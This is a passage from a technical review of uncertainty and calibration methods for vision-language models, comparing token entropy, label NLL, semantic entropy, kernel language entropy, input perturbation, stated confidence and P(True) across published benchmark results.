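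Calibration can also get worse when a VLM receives text instead of an image. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, first replaced the images in 4,500 visual questions with detailed written descriptions. They then gave the model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, new images generated from those descriptions.

| Input with the question | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 88.3% | 0.088 |
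| Written description | 72.3% | 0.254 |
| Image generated from the description | 84.4% | 0.149 |

Kim and colleagues argue that lost information can't fully explain the overconfidence, since an image generated from the description partly corrected it. The model seems to depend on having an image. But the change in ECE again matches the change in accuracy. With the description, ECE rose by 0.166 and accuracy fell by 0.160. The experiment shows that LLaVA answers these questions less accurately from text, but gives little evidence that text separately harms its confidence.

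Kim and colleagues' comparison of LLaVA with Vicuna-1.5-7B, the language model it was built from, is stronger evidence. They gave both models text-only exam questions and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. Vicuna got 53.9% right with an ECE of 0.201, while LLaVA got 39.8% right with an ECE of 0.420. ECE rose by 0.22 while accuracy fell by only 0.14, so LLaVA had become more confident as well as less accurate. But ECE rose by only 0.05 when they computed confidence from semantic entropy instead.

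The effect was much smaller in a newer pair. Qwen2.5-7B got 83.4% right with an ECE of 0.034, and its vision-language counterpart got 81.0% right with an ECE of 0.078. The cause is less clear here because the VLM, unlike the language model, had also been instruction-tuned.

Much of LLaVA's calibration error again came from its overall level of confidence. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number, cut its ECE from 0.42 to 0.095 without changing its accuracy. Kim and colleagues trained a small module to predict image vectors from the text, which lowered ECE to 0.037 and raised accuracy to 62.2%. They trained it on 2,000 questions from the same benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from training on similar questions. Blank images did not produce the same improvement.

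These results complicate comparisons between image and text inputs within one VLM. If training on images has already made the model worse on text, a small gap between the two inputs may hide a larger loss relative to the original language model.

### Evidence from newer models

No study seems to have repeated the IsoBench confidence test on models from 2026. The closest is *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), which uses a puzzle task where a person describes a piece and the model has to choose it from up to 24. The researchers showed the pieces to three models as an image or as a written description. They also asked each model how likely each piece was to be the right one, and calculated the entropy of the probabilities it gave. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain and about 3.2 if it finds all 24 pieces equally likely.

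| Model | Accuracy, image / text | Entropy, image / text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.9% / 66.0% | 1.74 / 1.56 |
| GPT-5 | 58.4% / 71.7% | 0.78 / 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% / 70.1% | No significant difference |

GPT-4.1 was slightly more uncertain with images than with text, as it should have been. GPT-5 was slightly less uncertain with images, although it made many more mistakes on them. For GPT-5.5, neither accuracy nor uncertainty differed significantly between text and images. These results support the idea that self-reported uncertainty barely responds to the form of the input, and that this problem shrinks as the accuracy gap narrows. Poelitz and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.66 for this entropy on images but no matching figures for text, so the effect of input form on error detection remains unknown.

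Token probabilities may respond more to the switch from text to image. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth et al., 2026) tested whether 13 open VLMs, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, could tell if a statement followed from a caption, contradicted it or did neither. Replacing the caption with the photograph it described lowered accuracy for every model, for example from 91.4% to 60.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. It also raised the entropy of the answer probabilities for 11 of the 13, so these models became less certain as well as less accurate.

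The photographs contain details that the captions leave out, so the content was not strictly the same and the correct answer often changed. To allow for this, Riedler and colleagues looked separately at statements that the photograph neither supported nor contradicted, and accuracy on these still fell by 12 to 42 points. The photographs did not make the task clearly harder for people, whose disagreement and confidence stayed about the same. A higher average entropy is not enough for detecting errors, and Riedler and colleagues did not test whether entropy rose more on wrong answers.

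## Token probability and entropy scores

Token-probability scores can show that a model nearly gave a different answer, even when ten repeated answers would all agree. But they measure uncertainty about the next word, which is not always uncertainty about the facts.

### Scoring a token and an answer

Two scores are standard, and Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, define them in the same way as Seifi and colleagues. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses only the token that the model wrote:

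NLL = −log *p*(written token)

Token entropy uses every token *v* that the model could have written:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

All the probabilities depend on the image, the question and the tokens written so far. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the written token had a probability of 50%. If one other token had the remaining 50%, the NLL and the entropy are both 0.69. If fifty other tokens had 1% each, the NLL is still 0.69, but the entropy is 2.65. The choice between the two scores makes little difference in practice. On the three short-answer benchmarks that Seifi and colleagues used, entropy's AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than NLL's.

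The score for an answer of several tokens is usually the mean or maximum of its token scores. If three tokens have entropies of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the mean is 0.33 and the maximum is 0.90. The maximum suits answers whose content depends on one token.

The sum of the token NLLs is the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability, and it tends to grow with answer length. This can make the score look better than it is. Wang and colleagues tested how well scores separate vague questions from clear ones on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The whole-answer probability had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for its per-token average. Answer length alone reached 0.73, so some of the difference may come from length.

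### The effect of temperature

A model turns its raw scores for the possible tokens, called logits, into probabilities after dividing them by the temperature *T*. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, where *u*(*v*) is the logit of token *v*:

*p*(*v*) = exp(*u*(*v*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*u*/*T*)

The sum runs over all tokens. For two tokens with logits 2 and 1, the probabilities at temperature 1 are 73% and 27%, and the entropy is 0.58 nats. At temperature 0.1, the logits become 20 and 10, the first token's probability rises to 99.995%, and the entropy falls to about 0.0005 nats.

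Seifi and colleagues generated their answers at temperature 0.1. Maximum entropy from that same run had an AUROC of only 0.62 on short answers, while maximum entropy from a second run at temperature 1.0 reached 0.75. The gain appeared on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | *T* = 0.1 | *T* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| MMMU | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| MM-Vet | 0.65 | 0.74 |

They explain that a low temperature pushes nearly all entropies towards zero. That can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If only two tokens are plausible, entropy always falls as the gap between their logits widens, so changing the temperature alone would not change the order or the AUROC.

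With more than two plausible tokens, temperature can change which prediction has the higher entropy. For example, if one token has a logit of 2 and five others each have 0.5, the entropy at temperature 1 is 1.54, compared with 0.58 for the pair above. At temperature 0.1, the six-token case has lower entropy than the pair, because the gap between the top two tokens now matters much more than the number of other tokens.

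Truncation probably matters too. Seifi and colleagues calculated entropy over only the smallest set of tokens that held at least 90% of the probability. At temperature 0.1, the likelier of two tokens passes 90% once its logit is 0.22 higher, which is a split of only about 55–45 at temperature 1. Splits of 60–40 and 99.9–0.1 at temperature 1 would therefore both get an entropy of exactly zero, so entropy could not rank one above the other. Seifi and colleagues turned truncation off when they computed P(True), because it would have distorted the probabilities of the two options. They did not test how much of entropy's improvement came from each cause, but a developer can avoid the truncation problem by using the full set of logits.

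### When a second run is necessary

If a system saved the logits for a one-token answer, it can compute the entropy at a new temperature without running the model again. The logits depend only on the image and the question, so dividing them by the new temperature gives the same entropy as a new run.

This doesn't work for longer answers, because the logits for each token depend on the tokens before it. If the original answer begins "a brown" and the run at temperature 1.0 begins "two", all the later probabilities differ too. Rescaling the saved logits would give the entropy along the original answer but miss any divergence between the two runs, which Seifi and colleagues consider part of the signal. Their comparison doesn't include the rescaled version, which would be worth testing on answers of a few words because it takes almost no extra compute.

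The effect of temperature on a whole answer is also hard to predict. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that raising the temperature at every step can even lower the entropy of a language model's complete output. This could happen if the higher temperature makes the model more likely to choose a first word with only one natural continuation.

*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) argues that, for uncertainty purposes, changing the temperature amounts to using a different language model. On that view, the second run, at another temperature, measures the uncertainty of a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answer. The second run is still useful in practice because it ranks errors better on short answers.

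### Why the scores fail on long answers

On long answers, maximum entropy had an AUROC of 0.57 at temperature 1.0 and 0.56 at 0.1, so a second run at a different temperature barely helps. On the MM-Vet questions, coverage at 20% risk fell from 0.38 to 0.06 when the models gave long answers instead of short ones, and mean entropy did no better than maximum entropy, with an AUROC of 0.52.

In a long answer, no single token determines whether the whole answer is correct, and many tokens have high entropy only because the sentence could have been phrased differently. Suppose one token in a 100-token answer names the key object, and its entropy is 0.9 when the model is wrong and 0.1 when it is right. That difference shifts the mean entropy of the answer by only 0.008. The maximum is no more useful if each of the other tokens has a 3% chance of an entropy above 0.9, because at least one of those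 99 tokens will then exceed it about 95% of the time, compared with 6% in a three-token answer.

Wording can also lower entropy. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) found that in image descriptions, nouns after "The" had significantly lower token entropy than nouns after other articles. The paper attributes this to "The" steadying the model's predictions. But "the" often refers to something already mentioned, so the next noun may be easy to predict whether or not the object is in the picture.

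If only some tokens carry useful information, a score that focuses on them should predict errors better. Hoche and colleagues ranked the tokens of each answer by how strongly the image influenced them. The mean entropy of the top half predicted errors better than the mean entropy of the bottom half. They then weighted each token's entropy by the image's influence on it. Averaged over seven VLMs, this raised the AUROC on four datasets by 0.02 to 0.04 over plain token entropy, which scored only 0.61 to 0.65.

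The weighted score needed tuning for each combination of model and dataset. With one setting per model, the gain over plain entropy ranged from 0.01 to 0.04. These datasets have short reference answers, so the results don't show whether weighting would make entropy useful for answers of several sentences.

### The probability of the option letter

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of finding the important token. If a model answers "[C]" and then adds a few words, a tester can use the NLL of the letter alone. Fazla and colleagues found this score, the label NLL, among the best rankers on 11 of their 12 models.

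Fazla and colleagues found that scoring only the label token worked better than scoring the whole response. Averaged over the 12 models, label NLL had an AUROC of 0.62, while the mean and maximum NLL over the response each had 0.59. Label NLL's lead over the next-best method reached about 0.05 on the two larger Qwen2.5-VL models. It needs only one run in principle, but the study sampled ten responses per question for every method, so a single-run version could do slightly worse.

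Token probabilities can also reveal uncertainty that ten samples miss. In an example from Seifi and colleagues, a model was asked which letter marks ancient Egypt and answered incorrectly. All ten samples agreed, so semantic entropy was zero, but the maximum token entropy was 0.42 nats, higher than on 84% of ScienceQA questions. If only two options were plausible, their probabilities would be about 85% and 15%. Ten samples would then all choose the more likely option about 20% of the time.

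Some errors also don't show up in the token probabilities. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the wrong city for a point marked on a map, yet its entropy was zero at temperature 1.0, and all ten samples again agreed.

Label NLL was a much less reliable measure of confidence. Its ECE ranged from 0.13 on Qwen2-VL-7B to 0.56 on MedGemma-4B, with 0.40 on GPT-4.1-Mini. However, these figures partly reflect how Fazla and colleagues rescaled the scores, dividing each by a value near the top of its range.

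This step can create overconfidence. If the value near the top of the range is 5, an option with a probability of 50% (an NLL of 0.69) gets an uncertainty of 0.14 and a confidence of 86%. The original probability is a more natural measure of confidence, although it can also be badly calibrated, as it was for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the tests by Kim and colleagues. The evidence therefore supports using label NLL to rank answers, but not to report how likely each one is to be right.

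### The same answer with different confidence

An answer alone gives little information about the probability the model assigned to it. A model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer whether the top two tokens have probabilities of 52% and 48% or 99% and 1%.

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's confidence can change while its answer stays the same. They used four open VLMs with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three benchmarks, GQA, VQAv2 and POPE. For each model on each benchmark, they used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. They compared seven confidence scores, including the token probability of the answer and several trained probes.

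On the original images, the median AUROC of the seven scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 across the twelve combinations. The researchers then made small, deliberate changes to the images that shifted the confidence scores but left every answer identical. When they used the correct answers to decide which scores to raise and which to lower, the median AUROC fell to 0.09 or less in every combination, meaning that wrong answers nearly always looked more certain than right ones. The AUROC of token probability fell below 0.5 in every combination.

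They also tried this without using the correct answers, on two of the seven scores. The AUROC still fell below 0.5 in every combination, ranging from 0.26 to 0.46.

These results come from deliberate manipulation by someone with full access to the model, so we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary photographs produce misleading confidence. The figures for unaltered images are a better guide to everyday error detection, although they are medians over seven scores and not results for token probability alone. The experiment does show that token probability isn't a fixed feature of an answer, since two images can lead to the same words with very different probabilities. A system that accepts answers above a confidence threshold therefore needs protection against altered images as well as a good AUROC on normal ones.

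The experiment also shows that answer format affects what an AUROC measures. When a right answer is paired with a wrong one on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions, the two answers are the same word in 24 to 53% of pairs. In those pairs, a score has to separate, for example, a correct "yes" from an incorrect "yes". On GQA and VQAv2, only 3 to 7% of pairs share an answer, so a score could do fairly well by tracking only which answers are usually right.

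### The limited evidence on closed models

Token-probability scores are largely untested on closed VLMs. Seifi et al., Hoche et al., and Khanmohammadi et al. used only open models. Wang et al. could not compute these scores for the Gemini models, which don't expose token probabilities.

The exception is GPT-4.1-Mini, which Fazla and colleagues tested using its token probabilities. Label NLL had an AUROC of 0.64 on the medical questions, compared with 0.57 for semantic entropy. This lead is larger than the average over all 12 models, so the method did not do unusually badly on the one closed model tested. But GPT-4.1-Mini is a small model and was answering multiple-choice questions, so we can't tell from these results how well token entropy would work on free-form answers from the strongest closed models.

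If an interface returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, a developer can still compute the NLL of a chosen option that is among them, but must approximate token entropy, which needs the whole distribution. If the interface returns only text, counting how often each option appears in repeated answers gives a rough estimate of its probability. On GPT-4.1-Mini, a score based on these counts had an AUROC of 0.57. Its advantage over guessing was about half that of the letter probability.

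## Agreement among sampled answers

When a model can only choose A, B or C, it is enough to count how often each option comes up in repeated answers. Free-form answers need an extra step, because "a dog" and "it's a dog" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before counting them.

### How semantic entropy works

Seifi and colleagues computed the score in four steps:

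1. The model answers the question at temperature 0.1. The score should predict whether this answer is wrong.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1.0.
3. A separate language model, the entailment model, compares these ten samples in pairs. Two samples join the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. On multiple-choice questions, the group is simply the chosen option.
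4. Each group gets a probability *p*, and the score is the entropy over the groups, −Σ *p* log *p*.

In the simplest version, a group's probability is its share of the samples. If all ten samples agree, the only group has probability 1 and the entropy is 0. If they split nine to one, the entropy is −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.33 nats. A five-to-five split gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give the maximum of 2.30.

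Not all the studies weight each group of answers by its share of the samples. Seifi and colleagues used the probabilities of the answers in each group, adjusted for length. Wang and colleagues used the probabilities of whole answers for open models, but had to use shares for Gemini. Shares make the score coarse, because ten samples can form only 42 patterns of group sizes and five samples only seven, so many questions end up with tied scores.

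### Graded similarity instead of groups

Semantic entropy either groups two answers together or treats them as completely different. "A poodle" entails "a dog", but "a dog" doesn't entail "a poodle", so they go into separate groups, just as "a dog" and "a car" would.

Kernel language entropy (KLE) uses the same samples and the same entailment judgements, but gives partial credit. For each pair of answers, the similarity *W* is the number of directions in which entailment holds: 0, 1 or 2. Seifi and colleagues turned these similarities into a matrix called a heat kernel:

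*K* = exp(−0.3 *L*), scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1

*L* is a matrix with each answer's total similarity to the others on the diagonal and −*W* everywhere else. The score is the entropy −Σ *λ* log *λ*, where the *λ* are the eigenvalues of *K*. It is low when the answers are all closely connected, because nearly all the weight falls on one eigenvalue, and high when they are unrelated, because the weight spreads evenly over ten eigenvalues.

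The table shows both scores for some simple cases, using shares for semantic entropy and the settings above for KLE.

| Ten samples | Semantic entropy | KLE |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 0.15 |
| Nine "a dog", one "a car" | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Five "a dog", five "a car" | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Five "a dog", five "a poodle" | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Ten unrelated answers | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy gives the same score to an even split between "dog" and "poodle" as to an even split between "dog" and "car". KLE scores the dog-and-poodle split less than half as high as the dog-and-car split, and lower than a set of answers with only one stray "car". KLE's minimum score of 0.15 does not affect the AUROC.

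### The collapse on multiple-choice questions

The number of groups depends heavily on whether the model chooses an option or writes its own answer. Seifi and colleagues report the following averages over their twelve models.

| Benchmark | Groups in ten samples | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, KLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (multiple choice) | 1.42 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 2.28 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
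| MM-Vet (short free-form) | 5.62 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| FSVQA (sentences) | 5.24 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| MM-Vet with long answers | 5.48 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA-Bench (long) | 5.35 | about 0.72 | 0.72 |

An average of 1.42 groups means that all ten samples chose the same option on at least 58% of the ScienceQA questions. On those questions, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. KLE can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones here either, because there is no partial similarity for it to measure.

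The sampler probably makes the collapse worse, because the samples are subject to the same 90% cut-off as token entropy. If a model gives option B a probability of 92%, the cut-off removes every other option, so all ten samples will be B. Without the cut-off, at least one of the ten would differ about 57% of the time. Seifi and colleagues did not test the method without the cut-off, so it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the models and how much from the sampler.

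The collapse lowers the AUROC less than one might expect. On ScienceQA, semantic entropy and token entropy both had an AUROC of 0.79. Even a score that only records whether there was *any* disagreement can be useful if wrong answers produce disagreement more often than right ones. If 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right answers do so, the wrong answer has the higher score in 56% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer (0.7 × 0.8), the right answer does in 6%, and the other 38% are ties. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.75.

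Ties are a bigger problem for a system that decides which answers to accept, because it must accept or reject all the unanimous answers together. If more than 20% of them are wrong, the system is unlikely to meet a 20% risk limit, since answers with more disagreement are usually less accurate. This probably contributes to the poor coverage on MMMU, where semantic entropy averaged 0.10.

### Free-form answers and the gain from KLE

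On free-form questions, the samples split into so many groups that the number of groups is no longer informative. In one MM-Vet example, a model named the wrong celebrity in a photograph. The answer's semantic entropy was 1.94, which requires at least seven groups among ten samples, but that was only the 44th percentile for the benchmark. Under KLE, the same error ranked at the 78th percentile.

Both scores used the same samples and entailment judgements, so KLE's overall lead (0.74 to 0.71) must come from how it treats partial agreement. Most of the lead is on MM-Vet's short free-form answers, where KLE was 0.10 ahead. The table shows no gain on multiple choice.

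Semantic entropy and KLE each require eleven model runs per question, plus up to 90 calls to the 7-billion-parameter entailment model, because each of the 45 answer pairs has two directions to check. Once those judgements exist, switching from semantic entropy to KLE takes almost no extra computation.

Cutting the samples from ten to five reduced semantic entropy's average AUROC from 0.71 to 0.68. In a smaller test on Qwen models, increasing the samples from ten to twenty barely changed the AUROC, from 0.67 to 0.68, but raised coverage at 20% risk from 0.21 to 0.27. Most systems would benefit more from using the compute for those ten extra samples elsewhere.

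### Does semantic entropy just count groups?

*Not All Inconsistency is Equal* (Shi, Yue and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that discrete semantic entropy, which is based on the share of answers in each group, mostly reflects the number of groups, so it can't distinguish harmless differences in detail from contradictions.

Shi and colleagues support this with constructed examples. In one, varied but compatible answers scored 1.52 bits, while contradictory answers scored only 0.97. Those scores match five answers split 2–2–1 and 3–2 respectively, so the compatible answers scored higher because they formed three groups instead of two. In another example, all the existing methods tested rated the pair "cut apple" and "process fruit" as more uncertain than the pair "cut apple" and "wash banana".

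KLE, which was not among those methods, would partly address the objection. With the settings that Seifi and colleagues used, a 3–2 split between unrelated answers scores 1.33 nats. A 2–2–1 split scores 1.23 nats if the three groups differ only in how specific they are, so that each answer entails the vaguer ones. KLE therefore ranks the two splits correctly, but only by a small margin.

Shi and colleagues also tested real answers from 13 VLMs on three benchmarks, including VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans. The table gives average AUROCs.

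| Benchmark | Number of groups | Discrete semantic entropy | Shi and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| MM-Vet-V2 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The criticism is largely right about what the score measures. Counting the groups achieves about 80% of discrete semantic entropy's advantage over guessing. Group sizes add some information, since discrete semantic entropy beat the count in 37 of the 39 model-benchmark combinations.

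The proposed replacement measures how far apart the groups are and how strongly they conflict, then averages the two. It improved the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. Distinguishing vagueness from contradiction therefore changes the ranking of real answers very little, even though the distinction is clear in constructed examples.

Graded similarity doesn't guarantee a better score either. The degree matrix, which did well on text, also uses it but scored below discrete semantic entropy in 36 of the 39 combinations. Wang and colleagues also found the degree matrix worse than semantic entropy at detecting unclear inputs. KLE's success on MM-Vet therefore doesn't show that graded measures work well in general.

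### Changing the image and the question

Slightly blurring the image before each sample alters the vision encoder's input, so an answer based on weak visual evidence might change. VL-Uncertainty computes semantic entropy over answers to progressively blurrier images, each paired with a rephrased question.

In the tests by Seifi and colleagues, this made no difference to the average AUROC. They also tried the changes separately on a subset of the data:

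| Method | AUROC | Coverage at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| With rephrased questions | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| With blurred images | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.67 | 0.14 |

VASE, a method that compares the groups of answers given to the original image with those given to a noisy one, looks more promising. The comparison is meant to separate the image's influence on the answers from what the model would output anyway. With five samples each, VASE averaged 0.71 and semantic entropy 0.68. But VASE also needs answers to the noisy image, so it may be fairer to compare it with ten-sample semantic entropy, which it only matched.

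Wang and colleagues ran a stricter comparison of VL-Uncertainty with semantic entropy. Both methods used five answers, the same sampling settings and the same entailment model, but only VL-Uncertainty changed the inputs. The task was again to detect unclear inputs. Each cell gives the AUROC of VL-Uncertainty, then that of semantic entropy.

| Model | Poor image | Vague question | Image not enough to answer |
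|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.51 / 0.59 | 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.69 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.59 |

VL-Uncertainty scored higher only once, by 0.01, and was about 0.035 lower on average. Most of the individual gaps are within the margin of error, but VL-Uncertainty is lower in nearly all of them. When Wang and colleagues allowed longer answers on two of the models, VL-Uncertainty moved slightly ahead on LLaVA for two of the three input types but stayed behind on Qwen.

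Semantic entropy scored much lower in this table than in the main test by Wang and colleagues, where it reached 0.85 on poor images with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.65 here on the same photographs. The main test used ten samples instead of five, a lower temperature, a different entailment model and answer probabilities. Because these settings all changed together, the cause of the difference is unclear, but it is about five times as large as the effect of changing the inputs. A new method can therefore easily appear to beat semantic entropy if the baseline's settings are poor.

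### Papers that report a benefit

*Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares three of its four authors with VL-Uncertainty, found that changing the inputs did help. It extends the earlier method to audio, video and 3D scans, and changes images in more ways, including rotating them and adjusting their brightness.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Uncertainty-o |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench, InternVL | 0.66 | 0.68 |
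| MM-Vet, InternVL | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Image captions, InternVL | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| MM-Vet, GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The conflict with Seifi and colleagues depends partly on the choice of benchmarks. They also found VL-Uncertainty slightly ahead of semantic entropy on MM-Vet (0.72 to 0.71), and it had the highest AUROC of any method on LLaVA-Bench. Its overall average was no better because it fell behind on ScienceQA, MMMU and FSVQA, which Zhang and colleagues did not use.

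Wang and colleagues changed only the inputs and kept the sampler and entailment model fixed. Zhang and colleagues compared complete methods in *Uncertainty-o*, so some of the improvement they found could come from parts of the method other than the inputs. The image results come from one open model and GPT-4o, and LLaVA-Bench is small, so a lead of 0.02 on that benchmark is weak evidence.

Shi and colleagues used blurred images and rephrased questions for every method they compared, at a temperature of 0.1. Because they didn't test plain sampling, their results can't show whether changing the inputs this way improves on it.

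On this evidence, plain sampling is the better default. Changing the inputs might still help with open-ended questions, but showing that would require a study that matches the sampler, as Wang and colleagues did, and tests for wrong answers instead of unclear inputs.

### An entailment model that can't see the image

All these methods depend on another model to decide whether answers mean the same thing. Seifi and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model, to judge whether one answer entails the other, without including the image or the question.

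Grouping answers by their text alone can cause errors in both directions. If the question is which cup is full, "the left one" and "the blue one" may be the same cup, but the entailment model can't detect that from the text and will probably put them in separate groups, which would make a correct answer look uncertain. Conversely, two samples of "the man in the hat" will go in the same group even if the picture shows two such men.

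Seifi and colleagues used the same entailment model for every sampling method, so its mistakes affected all of those methods. They did not test another entailment model, and a better one could change how the methods compare with token entropy or P(True). Wang and colleagues used a smaller model, DeBERTa, in their main test and did not check its judgements against human ones. DeBERTa also received incomplete answers, because the 20-token limit cut off 84 to 97% of the VizWiz answers from five of the open models.

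One alternative is to compare the model's reasoning directly with the input. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) uses a separate network to turn text, images, audio and video into comparable vectors, then gives more weight to sampled answers whose reasoning is coherent and close to the input. The gains over counting matching answers were small, and they were consistent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but mixed for the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5. In one case, on audio questions, the samples agreed more on wrong answers than on right ones.

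## Stated confidence and the model's judgement of its own answer

Asking a model how confident it is in an answer takes only one or two runs, compared with ten runs to sample ten answers. Two of the three usual ways of asking can be used even with closed models that return only text.

### Three ways to ask

The prompts that Seifi and colleagues used show what each procedure involves.

- For a stated confidence, the prompt adds "please rate your confidence in your answer between 0 and 100%". The model must return its answer and the number in a fixed format.
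- For abstention, the prompt adds "if you cannot answer confidently, return 'unknown' as the answer". Any reply containing "unknown" counts as an abstention, so the score has only two values.
- For P(True), a second run repeats the question, presents the model's answer as a "Possible Answer" and asks whether it is "(A) True (B) False". If A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.2, P(True) is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the uncertainty score is 0.25.

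P(True) needs access to token probabilities, but it can take any value between 0 and 1, so ties are much rarer than with stated confidence, which is usually a round number.

### Most stated figures are the maximum

Stated confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.60 in the tests by Seifi and colleagues, and varied little between short answers (0.58), sentences (0.62) and long answers (0.61). The main reason is that 80.7% of the responses with a readable figure stated the maximum confidence, whether or not the answer was right. If right and wrong answers state the maximum equally often, about 65% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer (0.807 × 0.807) would tie at the maximum.

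Models gave no readable confidence figure in 9.6% of responses, with rates ranging from 2.7% for Qwen2-VL-72B to 25.9% for InternVL2-2B. Seifi and colleagues gave these responses the highest uncertainty, so the score partly measures whether the model followed the format.

Their prompt may also have lowered the score, because it limited the models' output to the answer and the number. Xuan and colleagues let their models reason first, and the average AUROC on MMMU-Pro was 0.66. Several of these models were stronger, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

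### Calibration across image tasks

Besides their matched text and image problems, Xuan and colleagues tested stated confidence on ordinary questions about images and videos. The table gives accuracy and ECE for seven models. The video questions are the hardest of the three kinds in VideoMMMU. To answer them, the model must apply what a lecture taught to a new problem. On Visual SimpleQA, ECE covers only the questions that the model attempted.

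| Model | MMMU-Pro | VideoMMMU (hardest) | Visual SimpleQA | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% / 0.047 | 41.7% / 0.092 | 73.6% / 0.085 | 50.0% / 0.242 | 56.0% / 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% / 0.174 | 39.2% / 0.293 | 66.5% / 0.069 | 48.5% / 0.388 | 52.4% / 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% / 0.245 | 40.3% / 0.470 | 70.6% / 0.145 | 46.7% / 0.474 | 51.0% / 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% / 0.321 | 40.8% / 0.549 | 67.1% / 0.275 | 47.9% / 0.485 | 43.0% / 0.535 |
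| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% / 0.392 | 44.3% / 0.443 | 49.6% / 0.371 | 49.9% / 0.466 | 40.8% / 0.580 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 45.2% / 0.433 | 32.6% / 0.553 | 39.3% / 0.476 | 46.7% / 0.475 | 30.5% / 0.598 |
| Kimi-VL-Instruct | 38.7% / 0.492 | 30.7% / 0.571 | 35.3% / 0.421 | 42.6% / 0.482 | 28.3% / 0.612 |

Xuan and colleagues sorted the models into three groups. GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL-Instruct are ordinary instruction-tuned models. OpenAI's o1 and Kimi-VL-Thinking reason at length in text before answering. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also work with the image while reasoning.

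ECE exceeded 0.25 in 47 of 56 combinations of model and task for the ordinary and text-reasoning models. This count includes all three kinds of video question and three models not shown in the table (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-78B and Skywork-R1V2-38B). ECE never exceeded 0.25 for o3, but it did for o4-mini on three of seven tasks, including both mathematics sets.

GPT-4.1 and o3 differed in more than accuracy, because only o3's average confidence fell substantially when the questions became harder. Adding ECE to accuracy, as for IsoBench, gives GPT-4.1 an average confidence of 96 or 97% on MMMU-Pro, the hardest video questions and both mathematics sets, where its accuracy ranged from 41 to 65%. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so o3's average confidence must have been at least 69% on MMMU-Pro and at most 51% on the hardest video questions.

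The MathVista ECE figures may be too high for every model, because Xuan and colleagues may have marked some right answers wrong. In their test, InternVL3-78B got 47.1% of the questions right, while the much smaller InternVL3-9B got 62.6% right in *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026), also with step-by-step reasoning.

### P(True) does better than a written figure

P(True) averaged an AUROC of 0.71 in tests by Seifi and colleagues, compared with 0.60 for stated confidence from the same models. The models' token probabilities therefore carried information about errors that their stated confidence did not. However, P(True) was not much better as a literal probability, with an ECE of 0.25 before any conversion, against 0.29 for stated confidence.

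P(True) had the highest AUROC of any single method on sentence-length answers, at 0.72. Seifi and colleagues suggest that a true-or-false verdict suits these questions because each depends on one fact. They also suggest that P(True) does poorly on short free-form answers (0.63 on MM-Vet) because a one-word answer gives the model little to evaluate.

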